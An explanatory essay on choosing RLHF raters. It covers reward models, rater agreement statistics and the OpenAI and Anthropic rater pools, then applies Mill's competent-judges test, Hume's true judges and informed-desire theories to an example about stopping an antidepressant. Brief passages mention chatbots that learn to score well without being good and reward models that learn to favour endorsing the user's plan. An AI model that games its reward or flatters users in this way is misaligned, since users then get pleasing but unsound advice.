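# Whose Judgments Should Count When Human Raters and Domain Experts Disagree

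## How raters' judgments become a training signal

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, which gives it a lot of knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful to users. To turn it into an assistant, developers show people two or more answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This is called preference learning, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers also use such comparisons to test finished models.

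The people who compare answers are called raters, though technical papers also call them annotators or labelers. A lay rater has no professional training in the subject of the answer, while a domain expert has such training or long practice. The user, who asked the question and is affected by the answer, is usually neither. It matters whom a company hires because these people would often choose different answers.

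Suppose a user who has taken an antidepressant for eight months feels better, dislikes the side effects and asks a chatbot whether she can just stop. The model produces two answers. Answer A sympathises about the side effects, tells her that she knows her own body best and supports her plan. Answer B sympathises more briefly and explains that stopping suddenly can cause dizziness, nausea and anxiety, which people easily mistake for a return of the illness. It adds that the usual course is to taper, lowering the dose in stages with the prescriber's help. Eight of ten lay raters choose A, but a psychiatrist chooses B. Nobody asks the user, who might well have preferred A at first but changed her mind a month later.

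The psychiatrist is right about the pharmacology. She may not also be the better judge of tone, or of how much discomfort this particular user should put up with, but a single choice between A and B combines all three judgments.

### From comparisons to a score

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) divides the process into four steps. First, raters rank a chatbot's answers. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same answers. Third, the developer uses the combined judgments to train a reward model, which can score any answer. Fourth, the developer uses those scores to train the chatbot further.

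InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, is a well-documented example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave each rater four to nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and nine answers yield 36. The reward model was a language model with its final layer changed to return a single number instead of text.

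A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects those numbers to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. A one-point lead for A raises it to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

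With all eleven votes from the example, A wins eight to three, and the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 8/3, or about 0.98 in A's favour. Without the psychiatrist's vote, A wins eight to two and the gap is about 1.39, so her vote reduces A's lead but doesn't reverse it. A real dataset would probably not include her vote, since most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater to limit costs. The effect can also extend beyond this question, because a reward model generalises. If answers that endorse the user's plan tend to win, the model can learn to score endorsement highly on questions that no rater saw.

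The last step doesn't involve human raters. The chatbot writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because with enough training a chatbot will produce answers that score well without being good. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, depend just as much on raters but train the chatbot directly on their choices, without a separate reward model.

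The formula has a term for each answer but none for the person judging, so it treats raters as interchangeable. It makes the strong assumption that they all perceive the same scores, with some random error, and that their chance of picking the lower-scored answer depends only on how close the scores are. Suppose fifty lay raters all choose A and fifty psychiatrists all choose B. The best-fitting gap between the scores is zero, as it would be if all hundred people had found the answers equally good and chosen at random. The reward model therefore doesn't record that the two groups disagreed or which group knew about withdrawal.

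The formula also rules out circular preferences, in which people favour A over B, B over C and C over A. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, part of his course on RLHF, Lambert argues that real preferences routinely break these conditions. They drift during and after labeling, shift with the framing of the question, can become circular when the matter is complex, and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one number.

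The model can nevertheless describe the pool of raters it was fitted to very well. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the formula's predictions with the choices of the crowdworkers who supplied Anthropic's data. The match was very close for a reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness. The researchers concluded that people who use the resulting chatbot will prefer it at a predictable rate, provided that the crowdworkers represent them well. A good fit is therefore evidence that the reward model has captured what these raters like, but it doesn't show whether they were the right people to ask.

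### Four choices in every pipeline

Coyne also lists the decisions a developer has to make about raters: whom to select, what to tell them, and how to check and combine their work. Each decision can change which answer the chatbot learns to give to the antidepressant question.

The selection of raters is the most obvious influence on the training signal. A pool of crowdworkers will mostly choose A, and a pool of psychiatrists will mostly choose B. Which pool is good depends on the rater's role. On Coyne's account, a rater may be a stand-in for the designers, a source of evidence, or a representative with some authority of their own.

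Instructions can matter nearly as much, though Lambert notes that they normally stay between the laboratory and its data vendor. OpenAI did publish its instructions for InstructGPT. For the final evaluations, raters were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. They could favour a much more helpful answer that was slightly less truthful, but not in a "high stakes domain" such as therapy or medical advice, so B should win under that rule. For the training data, however, raters had put helpfulness to the user first, so anyone who found A more helpful had good grounds for choosing it. Ouyang and colleagues also generally told raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. This is sensible, but it works only when raters can tell that they lack the expertise, and someone who has never heard of antidepressant withdrawal would see no reason to skip the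 question.

A developer can check raters' work by comparing their judgments with an answer key that the designers wrote, or with other raters' judgments. If AI researchers write the key, raters are measured by how well they agree with those researchers, including on medical questions. Comparing raters with one another avoids this problem but rewards whatever the raters already have in common.

An aggregation rule then turns several judgments into one label. Kraus and Kroll (2025) describe the common options in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*. Majority vote keeps the most frequent label. Other procedures have the raters discuss their differences or bring in another person to settle them. A developer can also keep the whole distribution of answers, or count some raters more heavily than others. For the same eleven votes in the example, majority vote gives A, the distribution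 gives 73% for A, and a rule that sends disputed medical items to a psychiatrist gives B.

The right rule depends on why people disagreed. Kraus and Kroll distinguish noise, caused by things like lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from the raters' own beliefs and experience. They expect little legitimate disagreement about how many words a document contains and a good deal about whether its language is sexist. The antidepressant question involves both matters of fact and matters of opinion. A majority can be wrong about whether stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, but reasonable people can differ about how much comfort an answer should offer.

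### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same judgment. It flatters raters whenever one judgment is much more common than the other, because they will then often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each judge 200 answers and each calls 70% of them acceptable. They agree on 150 answers, or 75%. If they had labeled the answers at random in the same proportions, both would have said "acceptable" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both "unacceptable" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so chance alone would produce 58% agreement. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.40, which means the raters achieved about two fifths of the possible improvement over chance. If each had called 85% of the answers acceptable,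 the same 75% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.02, because chance alone would produce 74.5% agreement.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. For more than two, Kraus and Kroll recommend Fleiss' kappa if everyone has judged every item and Krippendorff's alpha if some judgments are missing, as they nearly always are in crowdwork. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that on a seven-point scale, ratings of 5 and 6 count as less disagreement than ratings of 1 and 7.

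When raters give numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from some raters being harsher than others or from inconsistency. If differences between answers account for 2 units of variance, harshness for 0.5 and inconsistency for 1.5, the intraclass correlation for a single rater is 2/4, or 0.50. Averaging the scores of four raters divides the variance from harshness and inconsistency by four, which raises the correlation to 0.80. Because both figures describe the same raters, a reported value means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to one rater or to an average.

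None of these statistics measures whether raters are right. Ten lay raters who all chose A would agree perfectly even if A were the worse response. Instructions can also lead raters to agree without making their judgments sound. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA research team that worked hard to get its coders to agree when classifying television programmes by violence. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

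### How two laboratories chose raters in 2022

OpenAI and Anthropic both described their raters in some detail in 2022, and they had gone about finding them in nearly opposite ways.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates by checking how often they agreed with the researchers when ranking answers and flagging sensitive content, with a soft cutoff of about 75% agreement on each. They also graded the replies candidates wrote to delicate prompts and asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers' taste therefore shaped the pool of raters before any training data existed, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the raters'. They also acknowledged that a rater who sees only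 the prompt may misread what the user wanted.

After screening one group of raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a separate group from the same vendors without the screening test. The screened raters agreed with one another 73% of the time and the unscreened raters 77%. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the screening seems to have made little difference to the overall verdict. But both groups were general contractors, so the comparison doesn't show how doctors or lawyers would have judged the medical and legal prompts.

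Bai and colleagues at Anthropic conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations with a chatbot tend to be better judges of its answers. They invited US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, found that roughly 20 of them were producing about 80% of the data, and assessed those 20 mainly on the sophistication and variety of their dialogues. They recruited others through Upwork with similarly light vetting. They did not filter raters on agreement and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that data from a varied crowd would be as good as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

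When Anthropic later checked about 320 comparisons, its researchers and crowdworkers had picked the same answer about 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.26. The 73% agreement among OpenAI's raters would correspond to about 0.45, although that figure compares raters with each other and not with researchers.

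Low agreement does not show who was mistaken, but Bai and colleagues did notice one clear weakness in the crowdworkers' judgments. The crowdworkers often preferred answers containing broken web links, even though they had been told that lying is not helpful. A rater can check a link in a few seconds, but checking a statement about withdrawal from an antidepressant takes considerably longer, and these raters had no instruction to do research.

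### The turn to paid professionals

Developers have since moved much of this work to people with credentials. In a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza (2026) traces the change to an industry worry that chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for serious use. Programming was an exception because a computer can test whether code works. A financial analysis has no such test, so the companies set out to create one and have paid professionals billions of dollars to describe in detail what makes work in their field good.

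Much of this hiring runs through intermediaries. One of the largest is Mercor, a San Francisco company that, by its own count, has about 30,000 professionals at work each week and has had both OpenAI and Anthropic as customers. Fortune (2026) says it recruits from a vast list of professions. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October, and the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes journalists doing such work too. A writer Dzieza calls Katya first came across Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting work that started at $45 an hour. At the advertised rates, an hour of a lawyer's judgment costs nearly as much as nine hours of a copywriter's, so a developer with a fixed budget gets fewer judgments when it pays for more expertise.

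OpenAI has consulted clinicians on questions similar to the invented one. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's work with more than 170 mental health experts on how the chatbot should respond to people in distress. It reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's desired behaviour. That figure measures whether responses met OpenAI's standard, not how users fared.

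Professionals also contribute in a different form from the raters of 2022. On Katya's project, people wrote a question, an ideal answer, and a long list of criteria that any good answer should meet. For the antidepressant question, a psychiatrist might require the answer to warn about stopping suddenly, mention tapering and acknowledge the side effects. Graders can then apply the list without knowing any pharmacology, but an answer earns no credit for anything the psychiatrist left off, however much the user would have valued it. Katya's next assignment was closer to the older kind of work. She graded real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions, and many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

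Anthropic still uses general contractors. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's AI research centre CRFM, quotes the company as listing data-labeling services and paid contractors among the sources of training data for Claude 4. In its document on the later Claude Opus 4.8, excerpted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, Anthropic also describes workers from outside platforms doing "preference selection". Written principles guide a model's behaviour alongside raters' choices. Anthropic says the later training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aims at the values in a written constitution, so the people who drafted it make some of the decisions about what counts as a good answer.

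## Mill's argument for trusting judges who know both alternatives

A developer who wants to give some raters more weight than others needs a reason to think those raters judge better. One very old reason is that they know both sides of the comparison. The best-known version of this argument is in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863), though Gibbs (1986) shows in *Higher and Lower Pleasures* that it closely follows a passage in Plato's *Republic*. Plato argued that the wise are the authority on which life is most pleasant because only they have experienced every kind of pleasure.

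Mill was defending utilitarianism, the theory that actions are right to the extent that they promote happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. Critics had called it a doctrine fit for pigs. Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as in amount, so a utilitarian can rank the pleasure of poetry above the pleasure of eating. He then needed a way to tell which of two pleasures is better.

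### What the test requires

According to Mill, one pleasure is more desirable than another if "all or almost all" the people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, and not out of a feeling of moral obligation. If they would not give up the preferred pleasure for any amount of the other that they are capable of enjoying, even though the preferred one brings them more discontent, then Mill concludes that its quality matters so much that quantity hardly counts.

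Scholars disagree about how the two statements fit together. Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, treats the stronger one as a possibility Mill allowed for and thinks smaller differences in quality can be traded against quantity. Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, argues that Mill meant the stronger statement to apply whenever one pleasure is of higher quality than another. The weaker statement is easier to apply to raters, because they never have to choose between one answer and any quantity of the other.

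Mill requires competent judges to be "equally capable of appreciating and enjoying" both alternatives, which takes more than having tried each once. He later adds that they should be in the habit of observing themselves. Crisp (1997), in a guidebook to *Utilitarianism*, gives the example of someone who doesn't understand a word of Hegel but enjoys reading him because it brings back memories of a beautiful lecturer. That person enjoys reading Hegel but can't tell anyone much about the pleasure of philosophy.

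Mill sets moral obligation aside because he wants to know what makes one pleasure better "merely as a pleasure". If a man spends an evening with a sick uncle instead of going to the theatre because he thinks he ought to, his choice is no evidence that he enjoyed the visit more. For the same reason, Mill limits the judges' authority to how agreeable each alternative is, apart from its morality and its consequences.

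If the qualified judges disagree, Mill says that the majority's view "must be admitted as final". This is a much lower bar than "all or almost all", since fifty-one judges out of a hundred would meet it, and he doesn't explain how the two rules fit together. He accepts the judges' verdict because nobody else is in a position to decide. Only people with experience of both can say which of two pains is sharper, or whether a particular pleasure is worth a particular pain.

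### Hume's true judges

About a century earlier, David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, had proposed a similar panel to judge works of art. His standard is the joint verdict of "true judges", who have good sense, delicacy, practice, experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

Delicacy is the ability to notice every ingredient in a mixture. Hume illustrates it with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

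A critic needs practice because a first reading is hurried and confused, and because showy work can please at first and soon become tiresome. Comparison matters because someone who has never seen a good painting may admire a crude one. A critic also has to be free of prejudice, which means setting personal interests aside and adopting the position of the audience for whom the work was made. Finally, a critic needs good sense to judge whether a work serves its purpose, which is to instruct if it is a history and to please if it is a poem.

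Hume's list includes requirements that Mill's leaves out, such as practice. Someone can experience both alternatives and notice very little about either. A rater who reads two chatbot answers once and clicks on the warmer one may be acquainted with both, but has had little practice and may not have imagined being the person who asked.

Hume and Mill also treat disagreement differently. Hume thinks some differences of taste are blameless because they come from age or temperament. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. No standard can settle such differences, and Hume doesn't suggest taking a vote. In a rater pool, his view would favour recording the whole distribution of judgments on such questions, whereas Mill's majority rule would produce a single label.

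### Do the judges discover the better pleasure or make it better?

Mill's wording allows two readings. On the evidential reading, one of two pleasures is better whatever anyone thinks, and the judges' preference is evidence of which one. On the constitutive reading, a pleasure is better because the judges prefer it.

Crisp defends the evidential reading by comparing quality with intensity. A judge calls a pain intense because it is intense; the judgment doesn't make it so. Since Mill treats questions of quality and intensity the same way, Crisp concludes that judges of quality are also reporting something they could get wrong. Saunders agrees, but notes that Mill's talk of judges "deciding" between pleasures could be read either way.

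Saunders names Elijah Millgram as a philosopher who takes the constitutive reading seriously. Millgram's *Liberty, the Higher Pleasures, and Mill's Missing Science of Ethnic Jokes* presents preferences as the foundation of Mill's theory, so that what promotes happiness depends on what experienced people prefer. One attraction of this view is that it needs no standard of value beyond what people want, yet still allows an individual to be mistaken, because people with more experience can correct him. In *On Millgram on Mill* (2004), Dale Miller disputes part of Millgram's wider interpretation, the claim that Mill was an instrumentalist, someone who thinks practical reasoning can only find means to ends that a person already has.

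Millgram discusses the example of misers. Mill and his father, James Mill, thought that people come to love money because they associate it with everything it can buy. Five dollars could buy a coffee or a used paperback, but the miser's feelings add up as if it could buy both, so he ends up wanting the money more than either. He has both kept money and spent it, so he seems to have the experience needed to judge, but most people who have done both are not misers, and they outvote him.

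Suppose most people became misers. On the constitutive reading, hoarding would then be the better pleasure. On the evidential reading, most people would be wrong because they were mistaken about what five dollars can buy. The evidential reading seems more plausible here, because we can identify that mistake without counting how many people prefer hoarding.

The choice of reading also affects how to treat dissent. Suppose ninety of a hundred qualified judges prefer one alternative and ten prefer the other, and a lay person who knows only one of the alternatives sides with the ten. If the verdict is evidence of which alternative is better, the ten are probably wrong, but they may have noticed something the others missed, so it is worth asking them. The lay person's preference is weak evidence, but it could still be correct. If the verdict is what makes one alternative better, there is no separate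 fact for the ten to be right about, and the lay person's preference doesn't count until they have tried both. A developer who accepts this second, constitutive reading must therefore be especially careful about whom to admit to the pool, because changing its membership can change which answer really is better.

Crisp supports Mill's majority rule by arguing that a majority of judges is more likely to be right than a minority. This is true only if each judge does better than chance and the judges don't all make the same mistake.

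### Who counts as competent

Mill calls it an "unquestionable fact" that people who can appreciate both kinds of pleasure prefer a life that uses their higher faculties. Suppose a man who has read a great deal of poetry says he prefers pushpin, a simple game that Jeremy Bentham had ranked equal to poetry. Mill could reply that the man never truly appreciated the poetry. But if the only evidence for this is that he prefers pushpin, the argument is circular, because no judge's preference could count against Mill's claim.

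Hume raised the same difficulty about his critics, asking how anyone could tell them from pretenders. He answered that whether a person has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, so people can argue about it with evidence. The key in the barrel is evidence of this kind, since it proved the kinsmen right to people who had no reason to trust their palates. Hume adds that their taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the barrel, but the bystanders would have been harder to convince.

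Crisp's account of competence remains partly circular. He adds that a judge must have enjoyed each thing "properly and to the right extent", which sensibly excludes the admirer of the Hegel lecturer. But somebody then has to decide what counts as proper enjoyment. Crisp suspects that Mill is relying on something like Aristotle's practical wisdom, the ability to give each feature of an experience the weight it deserves. An outsider would already need to know roughly what the right weights are to recognise people with that ability. Millgram also concedes that some circularity may remain. People who had always received electric shocks along with their liberty might not value liberty highly, and he asks what entitles Mill to ignore them.

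Saunders defends Mill differently. He argues that Mill's opponents already believed poetry is better than pushpin, and that Mill wanted only to show that a utilitarian could believe it too, not to prove it. This reading clears Mill of assuming what he set out to prove, but it also makes the test much less useful in a real dispute, because lay raters and experts who disagree about an answer have no agreed ranking to start from.

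The practical remedy is to define competence without mentioning the judge's verdict. "Took this drug for at least six months and has since stopped" is a good criterion because anyone can check it before the judge states a preference. A criterion such as "understands what matters in medical advice" works poorly, since people will tend to apply it to those who agree with them.

### People who know both and choose the lower

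Mill knew that people with experience of both kinds of pleasure often choose the lower one, and he gave two explanations. One is weakness of will, which leads people to take the nearer pleasure while knowing it is worth less, as when they ruin their health through indulgence. The other is that people lose the capacity for nobler feelings, which he calls "a very tender plant" that dies without use. Young people with high ideals go into dull work and narrow company, lose their taste for anything better, and settle for the only pleasures they can still enjoy. They no longer count as judges because they can no longer appreciate both alternatives.

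Mill's claim that people lose the capacity for higher pleasures before they settle for lower ones is probably true of some people, but he gives no evidence that it is true of everyone who ends up choosing the lower pleasure. Used as a general reply, it could disqualify anyone who disagrees. Using it fairly would require separate evidence that a person had lost the capacity, such as finding that someone with plenty of free time no longer enjoys the books he used to love.

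Scholars can also lose the capacity for some pleasures. Crisp quotes Alan Ryan's objection that a philosopher who is a "half-hearted sensualist" can't judge the attractions of a debauched life, any more than a sensualist flicking through Hume can judge philosophy. Crisp accepts that this is true of some people, but replies that many philosophers he knows are well able to enjoy physical pleasures, though he suspects that Mill, because of his upbringing, was not. Saunders answers that Mill's own tastes don't matter, since he would have only one vote, which should count for little if he lacked the experience. These replies save the test but leave fewer qualified judges, because a learned judge now has to show that he can still enjoy the simpler alternative.

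Two recent critics, Kristin Schaupp and Michael Hauskeller, point to people who seem to have lost nothing. Most people would not give up chocolate for any amount of reading, or sex for any amount of opera. Saunders has two replies. The first is that quantity can outweigh quality. Someone who would choose a small glass of good wine over a large glass of a worse one may still choose the worse wine if it is only slightly worse and there is much more of it. Similarly, a reader who is tired after hours of poetry can reasonably prefer cake.

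The second reply is that a fair test has to set some amount of one pleasure against some amount of the other. If people must choose between books and cake together and cake alone, they may choose both simply because they like variety. Pairs of chatbot answers often fail this requirement because they differ in both content and tone, as the two answers about the antidepressant do.

### Judges with the same education

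Even a large, unanimous panel can be unreliable if its members learned their preferences in the same environment. This is a serious worry under Mill's theory of mind, which holds that people come to enjoy things by repeatedly associating them with other pleasures. Millgram describes how Mill's father taught him at home and kept him away from other children. At eight, Mill discovered Pope's translation of the *Iliad*. He thought he had read it twenty or thirty times, and he later had to admit that other boys did not share his enthusiasm. A panel brought up the same way would probably agree about Homer, but their agreement would mostly reflect their upbringing.

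Millgram finds material for a reply in Mill's own writing. Mill thought that a habit of analysis strengthens associations that follow real causes and weakens those that rest only on feeling. This keeps most people from becoming misers, because they repeatedly find that five dollars buys only five dollars' worth of goods. On this view, a preference deserves more trust if a person still holds it after understanding what each alternative leads to. Millgram warns, though, that Mill's theory of association belongs to the history of psychology and isn't necessarily a plausible account of how minds work.

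Hume's answer doesn't depend on any particular theory of psychology. A bad poet may be fashionable for a while in one place, but Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. Agreement among people with different backgrounds is better evidence than agreement among the same number of people with similar ones. Agreement among fifty psychiatrists who learned from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests, at least on questions where their training could have misled them.

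### The antidepressant question under Mill's test

To apply Mill's test to the woman who wants to stop her antidepressant, a developer first has to decide what the two alternatives are. Stopping suddenly and tapering are more relevant alternatives than the two pieces of text, because what happens afterwards matters most to her. If the alternatives were the texts, almost everyone would qualify as a judge, since any rater who had read both would be acquainted with both.

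The psychiatrist knows the drug and may have watched many patients stop it suddenly or taper off. Unless she has taken it herself, she doesn't know what stopping feels like either way, so by Mill's standard she is a well-informed observer but not a competent judge. A former patient who has stopped in only one of these ways knows only that alternative. Only someone who has done both would strictly qualify, such as a patient who quit suddenly, went back on the drug and later tapered off. A crowdworker may know neither alternative or may be such a patient, and the developer would have to ask to find out.

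Eight of the ten lay raters in the example chose A, and two chose B. Suppose that only two of the ten had stopped in both ways, so that only they were competent judges in Mill's sense. Those two could both have chosen A or both have chosen B, and the vote would still be eight to two. The vote therefore doesn't show which option the competent judges preferred.

Mill's argument doesn't undermine the psychiatrist's authority on pharmacology. Researchers can find out how often sudden stopping causes withdrawal symptoms by following patients, which is more like emptying Hume's barrel than asking people what they prefer. Mill's judges have authority over whether avoiding those symptoms is worth several more weeks of side effects. The psychiatrist may also choose B because she believes a doctor has a duty to warn. Mill would disregard that preference when asking which course is more bearable, though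 the duty may still be an excellent reason for a chatbot to give the warning.

Mill's test is also of limited use for judging single answers, because he was ranking kinds of pleasure. Crisp imagines having to choose at six o'clock between reading Hegel and drinking a gin and tonic. No judge has experienced that evening, so the judges can report only on other evenings. If Crisp followed their general ranking every time, he would read philosophy until he could no longer enjoy it. He concludes that Mill's comparison works better for whole lives, and Beaumont likewise applies it to what Mill calls "modes of existence". Saunders suspects that Mill was wrong to move from pleasures to whole ways of living, but he too compares general kinds of pleasure.

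Competent judges could therefore support a general policy more easily than a verdict on A or B. People who have received both frank and merely soothing medical advice, and lived with the results, might overwhelmingly prefer frankness. That would be a good reason to train a chatbot to be frank about medicine, but it wouldn't show whether B was too brisk for this user.

To meet Mill's conditions, a developer would have to ask raters what they had lived through as well as what they had studied, and fix the qualifications before seeing any votes. Each comparison would need several qualified raters, since one person's judgment can't show whether "almost all" of them agree, and they should come from different backgrounds. Different subjects would also require different raters. A small fixed team of contractors, like OpenAI's for InstructGPT, is unlikely to include enough people who have come off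 an antidepressant in both ways, let alone people with the right experience for every other question.

Some questions would have no qualified raters because, as Crisp points out, each person can live only one life. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to have children can hear from parents and from people who stayed childless, but nobody has reached old age both as a parent and as someone who never had children.

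## Informed-desire theories and their critics

Mill left the decision to people who had experienced both alternatives, but on some questions nobody has. Other philosophers hold informed-desire theories, on which what is good for someone is what she would want for herself if she had the relevant facts and reasoned well. On this view, the best judge of a chatbot's answer would be a better-informed version of the user. Developers can't consult that person, so they need raters who can help them work out what she would choose.

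### Why actual preferences mislead

The simplest desire theory equates what is good for a person with what she actually wants. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces its appeal to despair over failed attempts to define goodness independently of desire, which led major philosophers from Hobbes onward to start from desire instead. But people often want things they know little about, such as a strong drug with long-term effects they have never heard of.

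Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, although the two are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. He adds that someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it and yet would love it. A person's actual desires can therefore include things that would harm her and leave out things that would benefit her. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, points out that desires can also shift with the framing of a choice or adapt to bad circumstances.

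The woman who wants to stop her antidepressant may choose Answer A because she assumes that stopping will have little effect. In that case she wants to stop without ill effects, which may not be possible.

### How much better informed?

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), saw that knowing the facts would not be enough. A man may drink champagne even though he knows it will disagree with him. Sidgwick explains that the man has foreseen the bad effects but not "fore-felt" them. The standard should therefore be what a person would want if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. The antidepressant user might be able to recite her risk of relapse but still give it little weight because she now feels well.

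Sidgwick also considered whether a choice is good if the person never regrets it. He rejected this because some choices change what people want, and a man could live "the life of a contented pig" without ever regretting it. He therefore considered defining a person's good as what he would want now, before the choice has changed him, if he accurately foresaw and vividly imagined the consequences of every course open to him. Later philosophers built on this definition, but Sidgwick thought it closer to common sense to define a person's good as what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason.

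Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), turned the forecast into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the times when they bear on the desire, without being told what to value. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. If the user dreads staying on medication because an aunt once had a terrible reaction to a different drug, her dread might fade once she had pictured often enough how people usually fare on the drug she takes. But a desire that rests on a mistake can still pass Brandt's test if it is too deeply rooted to shift.

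The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences. In an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he defined a person's true preferences as those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The last condition matters because an exhausted or depressed person can have every fact and still choose badly. Harsanyi also proposed to exclude antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism, envy or malice.

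None of these conditions rules out strange desires. John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and he need not be wrong about any fact. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life* considers a stricter standard, on which a desire counts only if the person formed it with a proper appreciation of the nature of its object. James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) is the best-known defence of a view like this. The stricter standard may exclude the grass-counter's desire. But if it does so because there is so little in grass-counting to appreciate, then what is good for him depends mostly on the worth of the activity and hardly at all on his desire. Somebody also has to decide what counts as proper appreciation, and Crisp's account of Mill's judges faced the same difficulty.

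### From "would want" to "would want me to want"

In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) changed which of the informed person's desires count. He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who is A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination, and no failures in choosing means to his ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

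Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows this, as well as how unappealing Lonnie would find clear fluids and how quickly they would help. Lonnie-Plus might well want Lonnie to want the clear fluids.

The change matters because being well informed alters what a person needs. A 2013 LessWrong essay co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She would benefit from looking up the screening times, but her fully informed self already knows them and so has no wish to look them up. If a person's good were whatever her informed self wanted for herself, information would never be good for anyone. Answer B would be worthless to the antidepressant user, since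 her informed self already knows about withdrawal. On Railton's version, the informed self imagines being back in the user's position and would want her to read Answer B.

Tastes and skills raise the same problem. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. The informed self's wish to tackle a hard problem is very weak evidence of what would make the labourer's life go well. In Railton's theory, the informed self can consider the labourer's actual abilities when advising him.

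Shemmer then asks what standard the informed self should use when giving advice. The informed self could have wishes for the actual person that do her no good, just as a man who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often may only be thinking of himself. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Shemmer instead suggests that the advice must be something the actual person could in principle reasonably accept. If she can't follow the reasons herself, someone she has good reason to trust must be able to. Suppose the informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permitted but didn't require. The informed self may want the actual person to convert too, but has no justification that she would have reason to accept. Shemmer concludes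 that even the most coherent version of Railton's view conflicts with ordinary ideas about well-being.

Railton has a partial answer. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the liquids available. Lonnie-Plus wants him to drink them because of those same facts, so Lonnie-Plus's wish doesn't make them good. Imagining the informed self is then mainly a way to discover what a person's interests are.

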